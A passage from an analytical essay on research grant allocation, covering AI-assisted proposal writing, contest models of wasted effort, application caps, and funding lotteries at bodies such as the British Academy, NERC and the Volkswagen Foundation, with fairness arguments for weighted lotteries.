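Something similar may be happening in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where proposals need 70 points out of 100 to qualify. Bulla and Mikula (2026) report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that about 5% of proposals now fall below that threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. Some proposals with 97 points went unfunded in the 2025 round, according to Science Business's *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. When the funding line is that high, the score differences that decide who gets funded are smaller than the usual disagreement between reviewers that Pina and colleagues found in earlier Marie Curie rounds.

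The evidence that AI caused the change in scores is the timing. Munger reports in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that scores were stable from 2018 to 2024, then jumped in 2025. Bulla and Mikula note that the jump "coincides" with the rapid adoption of LLMs, and they argue that AI-assisted writing has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance.

But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and there was no jump in the 2023 or 2024 rounds. Better models or wider use could explain the delay. The jump could also come from a change in who applied. Applications rose by 64% in 2025, which the European Commission attributes to researchers based outside the EU. Or reviewers may have become more generous, perhaps because some of them used AI too. A better test would have the same reviewers score a mix of old and new proposals without knowing which were which, and would compare applicants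 who used AI with those who didn't.

Proposals could all score higher and keep the same ranking, so higher scores alone do not turn funding into a lottery. Scores become less informative if weaker proposals gain more than stronger ones, or if the best proposals reach the top of the scale. Both seem likely here, because help with writing should benefit badly written proposals most and no proposal can score above 100.

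Funded grants show signs of AI writing. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, these terms became 52% more common at the US National Science Foundation, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. The increase was largest in fields close to applied technology and smallest in areas such as the humanities and environmental science. Sentences and abstracts stayed about the same length.

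Naser also estimated what share of abstracts had so many of these words that LLMs had probably helped substantially to write them. His estimates were 4% to 8% at the National Science Foundation, 3% to 7% at UKRI and 1% to 4% at NIH. He treats them as minimums, because an applicant can use AI without leaving these traces. The data include no rejected proposals, so they cannot show whether AI helped anyone win.

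Words associated with AI writing have recently become less common at the National Science Foundation and UKRI, though not at NIH. Researchers may be using AI less, newer models may overuse different words, or applicants may have learned which words to delete. A funder that counted these words to detect AI-written proposals would mostly catch applicants who used older models or didn't remove the words.

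### How much effort a competition uses up

Even honest competition consumes a lot of resources. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity". Economists have a simple model of how competition destroys value.

Imagine *n* equally able applicants competing for one prize worth *V*. Each applicant *i* puts in effort worth *x*ᵢ, and her chance of winning is her share of everyone's total effort, *X*. Her expected gain is therefore

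*V* × *x*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ

She keeps adding effort until one more unit would increase her expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² = 1. Since the applicants are identical, each contributes *X*/*n*. Putting that into the equation gives the total effort:

*X* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

With five applicants and a prize of 100, total effort is 80. Each applicant spends 16 on a one-in-five chance of winning 100, so she gains 4 on average. If all five halved their effort, their chances would stay the same and they would save 40 between them, but anyone who cut back alone would be less likely to win. With 20 applicants, total effort rises to 95.

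*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) applies a richer model to research grants. In the model, scientists' ideas differ in value, and the funder cannot see that value directly. Stronger proposals take more time away from research, but a good idea makes a strong proposal easier to write. In the paper's main example, writing a proposal improves the applicant's ideas enough to make up for a third of the time spent.

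"Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions" (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) concludes that the research lost to proposal writing can be comparable in value to the research that the grants pay for, especially when few applicants can win. The case of perfect judges shows why. To win, an applicant must write a stronger proposal than the best losing applicant would find worth writing. When a large field competes for one award, the best losing idea is almost as good as the winning one, so the winner has to put in work worth nearly as much as the project itself. If scientists also want grants for promotion or prestige, they will put in even more work, and the programme can leave science worse off.

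Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numbers on data, so we can't use the model to estimate how much real competitions waste. They do cite a survey in which academics at top American universities spent 8% of their total time, and 19% of their research time, preparing grant proposals.

Judges' mistakes reduce the waste in this model. When reviewers can't tell the best proposals apart, applicants gain less from spending another month on a proposal that is already good. An AI judge could increase the waste if applicants can practise on it and see their scores rise, because extra effort will then seem worthwhile even when the score is a poor measure of the project.

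Shorter forms may not help much either. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. The US National Science Foundation tried a two-stage process in two of its divisions, partly to reduce applicants' workload, but the total workload hardly fell. Gross and Bergstrom see both cases as support for their model, in which effort depends on the value and number of awards, not the application's format. But they describe the cases as anecdotes, and researchers may have needed extra time to get used to the new rules.

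### Applications and success rates

The table shows recent success rates at some large funders.

| Scheme | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, all awards, 2025–26 | 19,082 | 3,567 | 19% | 27% (2023–24) |
| EU Marie Curie fellowships, 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% | 16.4% (2024) |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2027 (projected) | 7,710 | up to 373 | 4.8% | 8.8% (2026) |
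| NIH R01 grants, established researchers, 2025 | – | – | 20% | 27% (2024) |

AI is not responsible for all of these falls. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* shows that the number of applications assessed dropped by 32% in two years. The success rate still fell because awards dropped by 53%, after the funder paused some calls and committed less money in advance. At NIH, the number of researchers who won an R01, its standard project grant, fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH now has to pay for some multiyear grants in one lump sum, which leaves less money for other applicants.

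The evidence that AI has increased applications is stronger in Europe, but still incomplete. The ERC's Starting Grants attracted 60% more applications for 2027 than for 2026. The ERC had also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone within ten years, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). The wider eligibility cannot explain the whole increase, since applications had already risen by 13% and then 22% in the two previous rounds. Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Rees and Wilsdon say it is not yet possible to tell how much of the overall rise AI caused.

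### Limits on who can apply

Each scientist can improve her chances by submitting more proposals, but if everyone does, they all lose time and the budget stays the same. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* calls this the Scientist's Dilemma and argues that a limit on submissions could save everyone time while leaving their chances about equal. Munger adds that when results look random, people have a reason to "buy as many tickets as possible".

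Funders limit applications in several ways:

- UKRI caps the number from each organisation in some calls. In 2025 its Proof of Concept scheme, which helps researchers turn discoveries into products, received more than 2,500 notices of intention to apply, and UKRI then imposed caps. For the 2026 round, UKRI allowed between one and four applications per organisation, depending on its number of research staff.
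- The ERC bars some applicants who scored badly in recent rounds. It announced stricter rules for 2027 but withdrew some of them after researchers objected, according to UKRO's *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for resubmission*.
- NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. In announcing the rule, it said that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.
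- Wellcome may cap how many applications to a one-off call go forward for review, and choose them at random.

NIH's limit targets people who use AI to produce proposals in bulk. It would do little about a surge of new applicants who each submit one. UKRI's caps control the total number of applications, but they move part of the competition into universities. Salmon cites a review of peer review for UKRI which warned that universities may be less experienced at choosing and may introduce new biases. If a university is allowed two applications and twenty of its researchers want to apply, all twenty may have to write something before it can choose.

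The 2026 caps also favour smaller universities relative to their size. A university with 2,400 research staff could submit four proposals, or one for every 600 staff, while a university with 400 could submit two, or one for every 200. This may spread money more widely, but researchers at large universities face more rivals for each place.

### Would free writing reduce the waste?

In the simple contest, applicants save nothing in total even if AI makes proposals almost free to write. If each unit of writing costs half as much, they write twice as much and still spend 80 in total. Gross and Bergstrom's equations imply the same when costs fall in equal proportion for everyone.

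Making proposals easier to write can also attract more applicants. Suppose entering has a fixed cost, which covers reading the rules, filling in forms and producing a first draft. In the simple contest, each applicant gains *V*/*n*² before subtracting this cost, so people keep entering until *V*/*n*² equals it.

| Cost of entry | Applicants | Success rate | Spent on competing | Spent on entry | Total |
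|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5% | 95 | 5 | 100 |

In this model, applicants together always spend the value of the prize, because people keep entering until there is nothing left to gain. Real competitions should waste less, since some applicants have advantages that newcomers can't match and the supply of qualified people is limited. If entry costs 1 in the model, a cap of five applicants cuts their total spending from 100 to 85 and halves the number of proposals reviewers have to read. Some of that saving will disappear if universities hold their own contests for the five places.

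AI could reduce waste if it made further effort pointless. If reviewers can't distinguish a model's proposal from a better-written one, the applicant has little reason to keep improving it. If chances of winning depended on the square root of effort, so that four times the effort counted only twice as much, five applicants would together spend 40 instead of 80. But each would then gain more from taking part, so more people would apply unless the funder limited entry.

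Extra applications have some value because they give the funder more to choose from. In the earlier example, with a validity of 0.26 and a spread of £500,000 in project value, doubling the number of applications would cut the success rate from 20% to 10% and add about £46,000 to the average value of a funded project. This assumes that the new applicants are as good as the old ones. The funder would receive five extra proposals for each award, so the increase would be worthwhile if each extra proposal cost less than about £9,000 to write and judge. AI might well bring the cost below that. But if AI writing also reduced validity from 0.26 to 0.20, the funded projects would be slightly worse than before, despite the larger pool.

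Much of the work created by extra applications falls on reviewers. If three people read each Marie Curie proposal, as in the rounds that Pina and colleagues studied, the programme needed about 18 reviews for every fellowship in 2024 and 31 in 2025. An AI judge could take over much of this work, which would weaken the case for caps on applications. Applicants could then send in many more proposals, each tuned on a model similar to the judge. With more proposals to choose from, the funder would be more likely to pick ones that scored well because of the tuning.

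## Funders' experiments with lotteries

Applicants can't improve their chances in a random draw by tailoring their proposals to please a judge. Several funders now use partial randomisation, in which reviewers decide which proposals qualify and a lottery picks some or all of the winners. They have done this mainly to treat applicants more fairly and to save reviewers' time. So far they have learned a good deal about who applies to a lottery, but little about whether they fund better or worse research by using one.

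### Where to put the draw

In 1998 the science journalist Daniel Greenberg suggested replacing expensive review panels with a draw among all qualified applicants. No funder seems to have gone that far. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, sort the lotteries that funders have actually run into three designs:

- A lottery among all qualified proposals. Reviewers decide whether each proposal is good enough to fund, and the funder draws every winner from those that pass.
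- A lottery alongside a panel's own picks. The panel chooses some winners directly, and the funder draws the rest from the other qualified proposals.
- A lottery for ties. The panel ranks proposals as usual, and the funder draws lots only among those it cannot separate at the funding line.

The first design keeps any bias or carelessness among reviewers from affecting which qualified proposals win, but it also discards anything they knew about which were best. It doesn't help good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject before the draw. When a panel picks some of the winners, outstanding proposals don't depend on luck, but the panel's biases still affect those awards. A tie-breaking lottery replaces only the arbitrary final choices between tied proposals.

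Suppose 100 applicants from famous universities and 100 from other universities submit equally good proposals. Biased reviewers pass 70 from the first group and 50 from the second. The funder has money for 30 awards, and a panel choosing all the winners would give 20 to the first group and 10 to the second. The table shows the average result of each method.

| How the funder picks 30 winners | Famous universities | Other universities |
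|---|---|---|
| Panel picks all 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Panel picks 15, lottery picks 15 | 18.6 | 11.4 |
| Lottery picks all 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Even the full lottery doesn't produce an even split of 15 each, because the reviewers had already been unfair at the bar.

Feliciani and colleagues compared the designs in computer simulations. In their model, a panel's rating of a proposal is the rating it would give with unlimited time and knowledge, plus a random error and a bias. Tie-breaking lotteries gave much the same results as ordinary peer review. When a lottery decided some awards and the panel picked the others, results varied widely with details such as whether the lottery decided 10% of the awards or 90%. But the simulations measured correctness against what the panel would have chosen with unlimited time and knowledge, so they cannot show which design would fund the most successful projects.

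A newer idea is to use the lottery earlier in the process. RoRI's *‘Lottery First’ methods* session was set up to explore this. Feliciani and colleagues describe one version, in which the funder draws a random sample of applications and a panel ranks only those. Wellcome's option of capping applications at random, described in the previous section, is similar. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but it doesn't reduce their biases, and a brilliant proposal can be eliminated before anyone reads it.

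### New Zealand and Switzerland

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, according to RoRI. The grants are worth NZ$150,000 each and support health research that could be transformative. Reviewers check that each proposal fits this purpose and is viable, and every proposal that passes has the same chance of winning.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries to break ties. It tried this in a fellowship scheme for postdoctoral researchers, then extended it to all its funding in 2021. In a 2022 paper, Heyard and colleagues described a statistical way to decide which proposals are tied. A model uses the reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's rank and a range of plausible ranks around it, adjusting for some reviewers being stricter than others. The draw includes only proposals whose range crosses the funding line. If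 there is money for ten, a proposal with a plausible range of 3rd to 8th is funded without a draw, one with a range of 12th to 19th is rejected, and one with a range of 7th to 13th enters the draw.

Under this approach, the size of the lottery depends on how much reviewers disagree. Few proposals enter the draw if reviewers mostly agree, but many could if reliability is as low as most of the studies described earlier found.

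### The Volkswagen Foundation's two routes

*The experimental research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, 2022) describes a lottery that the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder independent of the carmaker, ran alongside its jury's picks from 2017 to 2020. The lottery was part of a scheme called Experiment!, which gave grants of up to €120,000 for up to 18 months to test risky ideas in science and engineering. The scheme received 5,051 applications over eight calls, four of them before the lottery began, and funded 183.

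In each call, the foundation's staff cut several hundred applications to between 100 and 130. A jury of eight to ten scientists, who did not know who the applicants were, identified 45 to 85 sound proposals and chose 15 to 20 winners. The foundation then put all the sound proposals, including the jury's winners, into a lottery drum and drew as many winners as the jury had chosen. If it drew one of the jury's choices, it did not draw a replacement.

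The foundation left the jury's favourites in the lottery, so the draw was a random sample of all the sound proposals. If it had taken them out, the winners would have come only from proposals the jury had passed over, and the jury's judgement would have looked better than it was.

The foundation hoped the lottery would help young researchers, women and people working on neglected subjects, who had made the shortlist but rarely won. But the foundation also doubled the number of awards, which alone could broaden the mix of winners. And most rejected applicants were never entered in the draw.

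The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and the Austrian Science Fund have also combined panel picks with a lottery, according to Feliciani and colleagues.

### A lucky draw at a British research council

Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, introduced a lottery in 2023 as part of a new scheme, Pushing the Frontiers. A panel funds the top proposals directly, and a draw decides among those in the next band. NERC made 112 awards from 606 applications in the scheme's first four rounds, according to UKRI (2025).

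UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) reports that gaps between groups of applicants were about half as large in NERC's scheme as in the schemes it replaced. White applicants' lead in success rate over other ethnic groups fell from about 16 percentage points to about 9. But the draws happened to favour minority applicants. With average luck, the gap would have been about 12 points, so luck explains roughly three of the seven points of improvement.

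The remaining four points could have other causes, since NERC changed its scoring and other parts of the process at the same time. The change in the gap could also have been due to chance. UKRI calculated that even a lottery among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because reviewers had rated a disproportionate share of minority applicants' proposals as unfundable.

The number of applications was almost the same as before the lottery. NERC limits how many each university can submit, so the number could not have risen much even if the lottery made the scheme more attractive.

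### The British Academy

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, awards Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 over two years. Its fellows used to choose the winners. Since 2022 they have only decided which applications are good enough, and a lottery has picked the winners from those.

Ken Emond, the academy's head of research awards, says assessors used to spend significant time on "very fine distinctions" between applications (Schulz, 2024). Now about 60% of applications meet the quality threshold and enter a draw. The fellows can't select any for funding directly, so even the application they like best has to win the draw.

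Applications have roughly doubled since the lottery began.

| Period | Applications per round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | about 600 | – |
| First year of the lottery, 2022–23 | about 850 | – |
| Mid-2024 | about 900 | 27% |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 18% |
| 2025–26 | over 1,200 | 19% |

The British Academy made 244 awards worth over £2.2 million in the 2025–26 round. The success rate fell because applications grew so quickly, although in 2024 Emond had expected extra money to raise it. If the usual 60% of applicants met the quality threshold, each of them had about a 32% chance of winning an award, down from 45% in 2024.

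The lottery did not cause all of this growth. As the first section noted, applications across 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) tried to isolate the lottery's effect by comparing the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes. If applications to all three had grown equally, the lottery would probably not be the reason. They found that the small grants gained about 500 extra applicants a year.

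This method removes the effect of trends that all three schemes share, but not the effect of anything else that affected only the small grants. The lottery also came with publicity. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, thinks the "signalling effect" of such a radical change encouraged people who had ruled themselves out, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

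### Who applied and who won

The academy has reported large increases in the share of grants going to ethnic minority researchers. More of them may have applied, each may have had a better chance, or both, so the table shows applications and success rates separately. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show a group's success rate as a percentage of everyone else's, so 100% means equal chances.

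| Group | Applications, before → after | Awards, before → after | Relative chance, before | Relative chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 83% | 87% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | 66% | 74% |
| All non-white applicants | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 70% | 96% |

The first two rows come from the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), and the last from Times Higher Education's slightly earlier report.

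Asian researchers' share of awards rose by six points. The larger number of Asian applicants would have raised that share by about five points even if their relative chance had stayed at 83%. Rounding could explain the changes in relative chance in the first two rows.

The last row suggests a bigger improvement in chances. Non-white researchers' share of awards rose from 19% to 34%, while their larger share of applications alone would have raised it to about 27%. But Asian and Black applicants account for little of this gap, so it must come mostly from other groups, from luck in the draw, or from differences between the two sets of figures.

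Thomas and colleagues' results support the view that the lottery mainly changed who applied. Applications increased in every group they examined, most of all among Asian and British Asian researchers. Their study did not cover who won. Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region, according to Campus Morning Mail's *brits trial lucky dip for research funding*. So announcing a lottery may have done more for diversity than the draw itself.

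The evidence on institutions is weaker. The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports that first-year winners came from 93 institutions, some of which had never won one of these grants before. A scheme with more applicants might achieve that under any system. The share of awards going to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London and to independent scholars rose from 85% to 87%, although applications from outside those three places did not increase. The lottery could have caused this rise, but a change of two percentage points could also be due to chance.

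### Do lottery winners do as well?

We don't yet know whether projects chosen by lottery do as well as those chosen by a panel. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see the results of two-year grants.

The British Academy's lottery will show what difference a grant makes. Qualified winners and losers differ only by chance, so if the winners later publish more, the money is probably the reason. Clarke hopes to learn whether a grant helps researchers stay in academia or win further funding, according to an article republished by the Scottish Community Alliance. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues made a similar comparison with New Zealand's Explorer Grants. But neither scheme has panel winners from the same round to compare with the lottery winners. Using panel winners from earlier years would be unreliable, especially at the British Academy,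 where the applicants have changed so much.

The Volkswagen Foundation's design does allow a fair comparison, and the foundation commissioned an independent evaluation. By 2022 the evaluators had found no major drawbacks, but many projects were still unfinished because of the pandemic.

Even complete results could easily show no clear difference between the jury's picks and the drawn projects if the jury had real skill. Suppose the jury picked 17 winners from 60 sound proposals in each of the four calls. A draw of 17 would repeat about five of its choices, so the foundation would fund about 29 projects per call, or 117 in total, which matches the actual number. The evaluation would then compare 68 jury picks with 68 drawn projects. If the jury's predictive validity were 0.26, its picks should be better by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the margin of error would be slightly larger than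 that.

A lottery could provide a better test if the funder had reviewers score every qualified proposal, ignored the scores in the draw, and later compared the scores with the winners' results. Low-scoring proposals would be as likely to win as high-scoring ones, which would avoid much of the problem of studying only the judges' favourites. The funder could test an AI judge's scores on the same projects at little extra cost. With 244 winners per round, the funder would need about four rounds to reliably distinguish a validity of 0.1 from zero.

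Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, says that a funder running an experiment should use a design that can show cause and effect, declare its main outcome and analysis plan in advance, and commit to publishing whatever it finds. Few funders plan their lotteries this carefully. Stafford and his colleagues at RoRI are also developing a standard set of outcomes, including project quality and applicants' time, to make results from different funders comparable.

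### What applicants and reviewers think

In a Publons survey of 4,700 people who had reviewed proposals, 78% called peer review the best way to allocate grants, according to Roumbanis (2019), who favours lotteries.

People who have applied to a lottery seem more open to the idea, at least for small or risky grants. A 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, led by Mengyao Liu, found that 63% supported using a lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Winners were more supportive than losers, and people who strongly dislike lotteries may not have applied.

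Applicants were more sceptical at the University of Leeds, which used a lottery in 2023 for part of an internal fund to improve research culture (Davies and Ingram, *Sceptics and champions*, 2025). Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. Proposals with six yeses won automatically. The six proposals with five yeses entered a draw, because there was only enough money left to fund one of them.

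Of the 12 applicants who answered the questionnaire, four were not at all convinced by the reasons for the lottery and two were totally convinced. Seven said the lottery had not influenced their decision to apply, while three said it had put them off. One asked what model the university had used for the randomisation and how it was trained, so funders may need to explain that a lottery involves no AI or judgement.

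Reviewers were more positive, but the lottery changed how some of them thought about the bar for entering the draw. One realised that every extra proposal they passed would reduce the others' chances. Another hoped that borderline proposals would get through to the draw. If reviewers start passing or failing proposals to influence the odds, they could bring back some of the bias the lottery was meant to remove. Several reviewers also wanted an option between yes and no.

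The lottery did not save these reviewers much effort. Four of the seven who responded said they had spent as long as usual, and the other three weren't sure. The university needed 14 reviewers, down from 20 the year before, but it had also changed how it assigned them. Davies and Ingram find little evidence elsewhere that lotteries save reviewers time. This may be because reviewers still have to read every proposal carefully to decide whether it passes.

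These answers come from a handful of people at one university, where the draw decided a single award. They are better evidence of how people feel about the idea of a lottery than of how a lottery works in practice.

### Objections to lotteries

The most serious objection is that a lottery will fund worse research. How much worse depends on how well reviewers could have ranked the qualified proposals. In the British Academy's 2025–26 round, about 770 applications probably qualified for 244 grants. Suppose reviewers' scores for these applications had a correlation of just 0.1 with the projects' value, and that value had a standard deviation of £10,000. Funding the highest-scoring 244 would then add about £1,100 of value per grant compared with a lottery, or £270,000 in total. That is roughly £350 per qualified application, so ranking them would be worthwhile if it cost less than £350 each.

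So even for small grants, a lottery is justified only if ranking is almost useless, expensive or unfair, and weak judgement alone is not enough. An AI judge could rank the 770 applications at very little cost, but this helps only if its ranking still has some validity once applicants start tailoring their proposals to the model.

There is also a case for letting a panel pick a few winners. In Fang and colleagues' analysis of NIH grants, scores barely separated most good proposals, but the very best stood out. A lottery among all qualified proposals would give these top proposals the same chance of funding as the rest.

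Applicants in a lottery still have to pass the bar, and most of those in the New Zealand survey said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This answers some critics' worry that people will put less care into their proposals if luck decides the outcome, but it also undercuts the hope that a lottery would reduce wasted effort. If each application takes as long as before and twice as many people apply, the total writing time doubles. The contest model in the previous section suggests that applicants should at least stop polishing once they are sure of passing, but few can be sure.

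Feedback is simpler under a lottery, though not always more useful. The British Academy tells unsuccessful applicants either that their application was not strong enough or that it lost the draw. Those who lost the draw learn that their proposal was good enough, but not how to improve it. At Leeds, some applicants could not tell from the rejection email which had happened. Funders also need to decide whether people who lose the draw can enter the same proposal again. If they can, qualified proposals could build up from round to round.

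Winning a grant by lottery might carry less prestige. One person at Leeds asked whether it would be fair to cite such a grant in a promotion application. The Volkswagen Foundation avoided this problem by not telling winners whether they were chosen by the jury or by lottery. Losing a lottery may be easier to bear, though. Shah says rejected applicants can tell their universities that they passed the quality test and were unlucky, and anecdotal evidence suggests that early-career researchers like this.

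Another worry is that lotteries undermine public trust, since a funder that draws lots is admitting that its experts can't tell which proposals are best. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) replies that luck has always helped decide which proposals above a certain quality get funded. The evidence on reviewer disagreement supports this, and a funder that draws lots openly is at least honest about it. But people may accept a flawed judgement more readily than a fair draw, because a panel can give reasons for its decision and an applicant can dispute them.

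Some applicants at Leeds objected that a lottery cannot make allowances for disadvantage. A reviewer may give an inexperienced researcher the benefit of the doubt, but in a draw she has the same chance as a professor. A funder could run separate draws for early-career applicants or give them extra entries, but it would have to state openly how much help each group should get.

Many of these objections matter more for large awards. The British innovation charity Nesta supports random allocation, especially when judging proposals costs a lot relative to the grants, as in small schemes for early-stage researchers. It is less sure about using lotteries for large research facilities, where there are few competitors and politicians might not accept the result.

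## Ways to limit how much an AI score decides

A funder with an AI judge's ranking has options between funding the top of the list and drawing lots among everyone who qualifies. It can use the scores to set each applicant's odds, or use them only for the easiest decisions. It can also hold back most of the money until projects have produced some results.

### A lottery weighted by merit

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that when more people deserve something than can have it, always choosing the highest scorers is unfair. The paper builds on the philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness. In that theory, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her, for example because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides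 the other's claim, while a coin toss at least gives both a chance. Broome argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all.

Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. People with stronger claims should have better chances, and everyone with a claim should have some chance. A fixed ranking fails both conditions because everyone below the funding line has no chance, however close they came to it. A lottery with equal odds fails the first.

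A fixed ranking can do more harm when people face many decisions. Employers that buy the same screening software may all reject the same person, and over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue. Early decisions can also affect later ones. A scientist who wins a first grant has more results to show in her next application, so a rival who narrowly lost may fall further behind.

Jain and colleagues propose a weighted lottery. The allocator draws one winner at a time, and each remaining applicant's chance of being drawn is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all remaining claims. If three applicants with claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compete for one grant in each of ten separate competitions, they will win five, three and two grants on average.

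| Strength of claim | Wins under a fixed ranking | Average wins in the lottery | Chance of at least one win in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 89% |

The weakest applicant has an 80% chance of losing each draw, so her chance of losing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

This fairness reduces the number of projects that succeed. If the claims are also the projects' chances of success, funding the top applicant ten times produces 5 successes on average. The weighted lottery produces 10 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 3.8, and a lottery with equal odds produces 3.3.

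The example also assumes that the winner keeps competing. If she dropped out after winning, a fixed ranking would fund the second applicant next and then the third. The lottery therefore helps most when the same people can win repeatedly, or when there are so many applicants that a fixed ranking would never fund those lower down.

An AI judge's raw scores would make poor lottery weights because they bunch together. If a funder had weighted a lottery by Gemma's scores in one UKRI call, a proposal one standard deviation above average would have had only about 14% better odds than a proposal one standard deviation below, which is close to an equal lottery. The funder would first have to convert the scores into estimates of how strong each claim is, and it would need results from past projects to do that well.

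### How much to leave to chance

A lottery among everyone with a claim can produce absurd results. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be terrible for the second to win the draw. Jain and colleagues take this objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker and propose a partial lottery in response. The allocator accepts the strongest applicants, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in between. An allocator with 100 grants could give 50 to the top 50 applicants and draw the other 50 winners from the next 100.

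In their simulations, a partial lottery of this kind lowered the expected share of good choices by less than 5 percentage points. In one set of simulations, each decision-maker could accept a quarter of the applicants. When there were at least three decision-makers, a lottery that reduced the expected value by about 2% also reduced the share of applicants whom they all rejected by more than 20%.

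They also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to test ways of choosing whom to help, with the aim of finding those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When there were places for a quarter of them, picking the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Filling half of the places by a weighted lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

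Another version based the odds on disagreement between models. The researchers trained the same kind of model 11 times on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place, and the others' odds depended on how many models had put them there. For one kind of model, this assigned 32% of the places by chance and lowered the result by just 0.2 percentage points. The drop was probably so small because the predictions barely separated people near the cut-off. An allocator with a more accurate ranking would lose more by randomising.

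Jain and colleagues would leave more to chance when many claims are similar, when predictions are uncertain, and when several allocators tend to reject the same people, and less when claims differ greatly. Randomising also has greater drawbacks when only a small share of applicants can win. They would not use a lottery in criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how they compare with other defendants.

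### Do researchers have a claim to grants?

The argument from claims fits unemployment support better than research funding. An unemployed person may have a claim to help because she needs it. A research funder usually wants knowledge or cures, so a project's promise is a reason to fund it, but it doesn't mean the funder owes the scientist money. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome himself makes this distinction, counting only duties owed to the candidate as claims.

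Larue, in *Funding Research Randomly*, applies Broome's theory to grants by making a researcher's claim depend on how likely her work is to produce the best science. This seems to treat the funder's reason for choosing her as something it owes her. A defender could reply, as Jain and colleagues do about jobs, that merit creates a claim once there is an opening. A funder that invites applications and promises to judge them on merit does owe its applicants something, but that may be only an honest judgement, not a chance of winning.

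Even if researchers have claims to funding, the benefits of research can outweigh them. On Piller's reading, the perfectly fair response to two equal claims on one grant is to fund neither, since both applicants then get the same. A lottery is less fair, but a funder should still hold one because wasting the money would be worse. If benefits can justify that departure from perfect fairness, they can also justify funding the stronger project without a lottery when patients have enough to gain from it.

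Gildenhuys argues for lotteries without assuming that anyone has a claim to a particular grant. He thinks lotteries award money no more fairly than peer review does, but that they make science fairer as an institution by spreading the benefits of being a scientist more evenly.

Research money also differs from a kidney because a funder can divide it. Broome's rule is to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) gives the example of a man who owes one friend 20 and another 60 but has only 40. The fair solution is to pay them 10 and 30. A funder that accepts Broome's theory should therefore hold a lottery only if smaller grants would achieve little.

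### Randomising only where scores overlap

Larue's own case for a lottery relies less on claims than on reviewers' inability to reliably rank the proposals that meet a minimum standard. He would have reviewers remove the proposals below that standard and then draw lots among the rest. But being unable to rank proposals does not by itself justify a lottery. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a funder that knows the probabilities involved can never improve its expected results by randomising, because a lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might make, and an average cannot be higher than the best of them.

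The argument for randomising therefore needs a funder that does not trust any estimate of the probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues think this is often realistic, since models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice. Their method, MERIT, has four steps:

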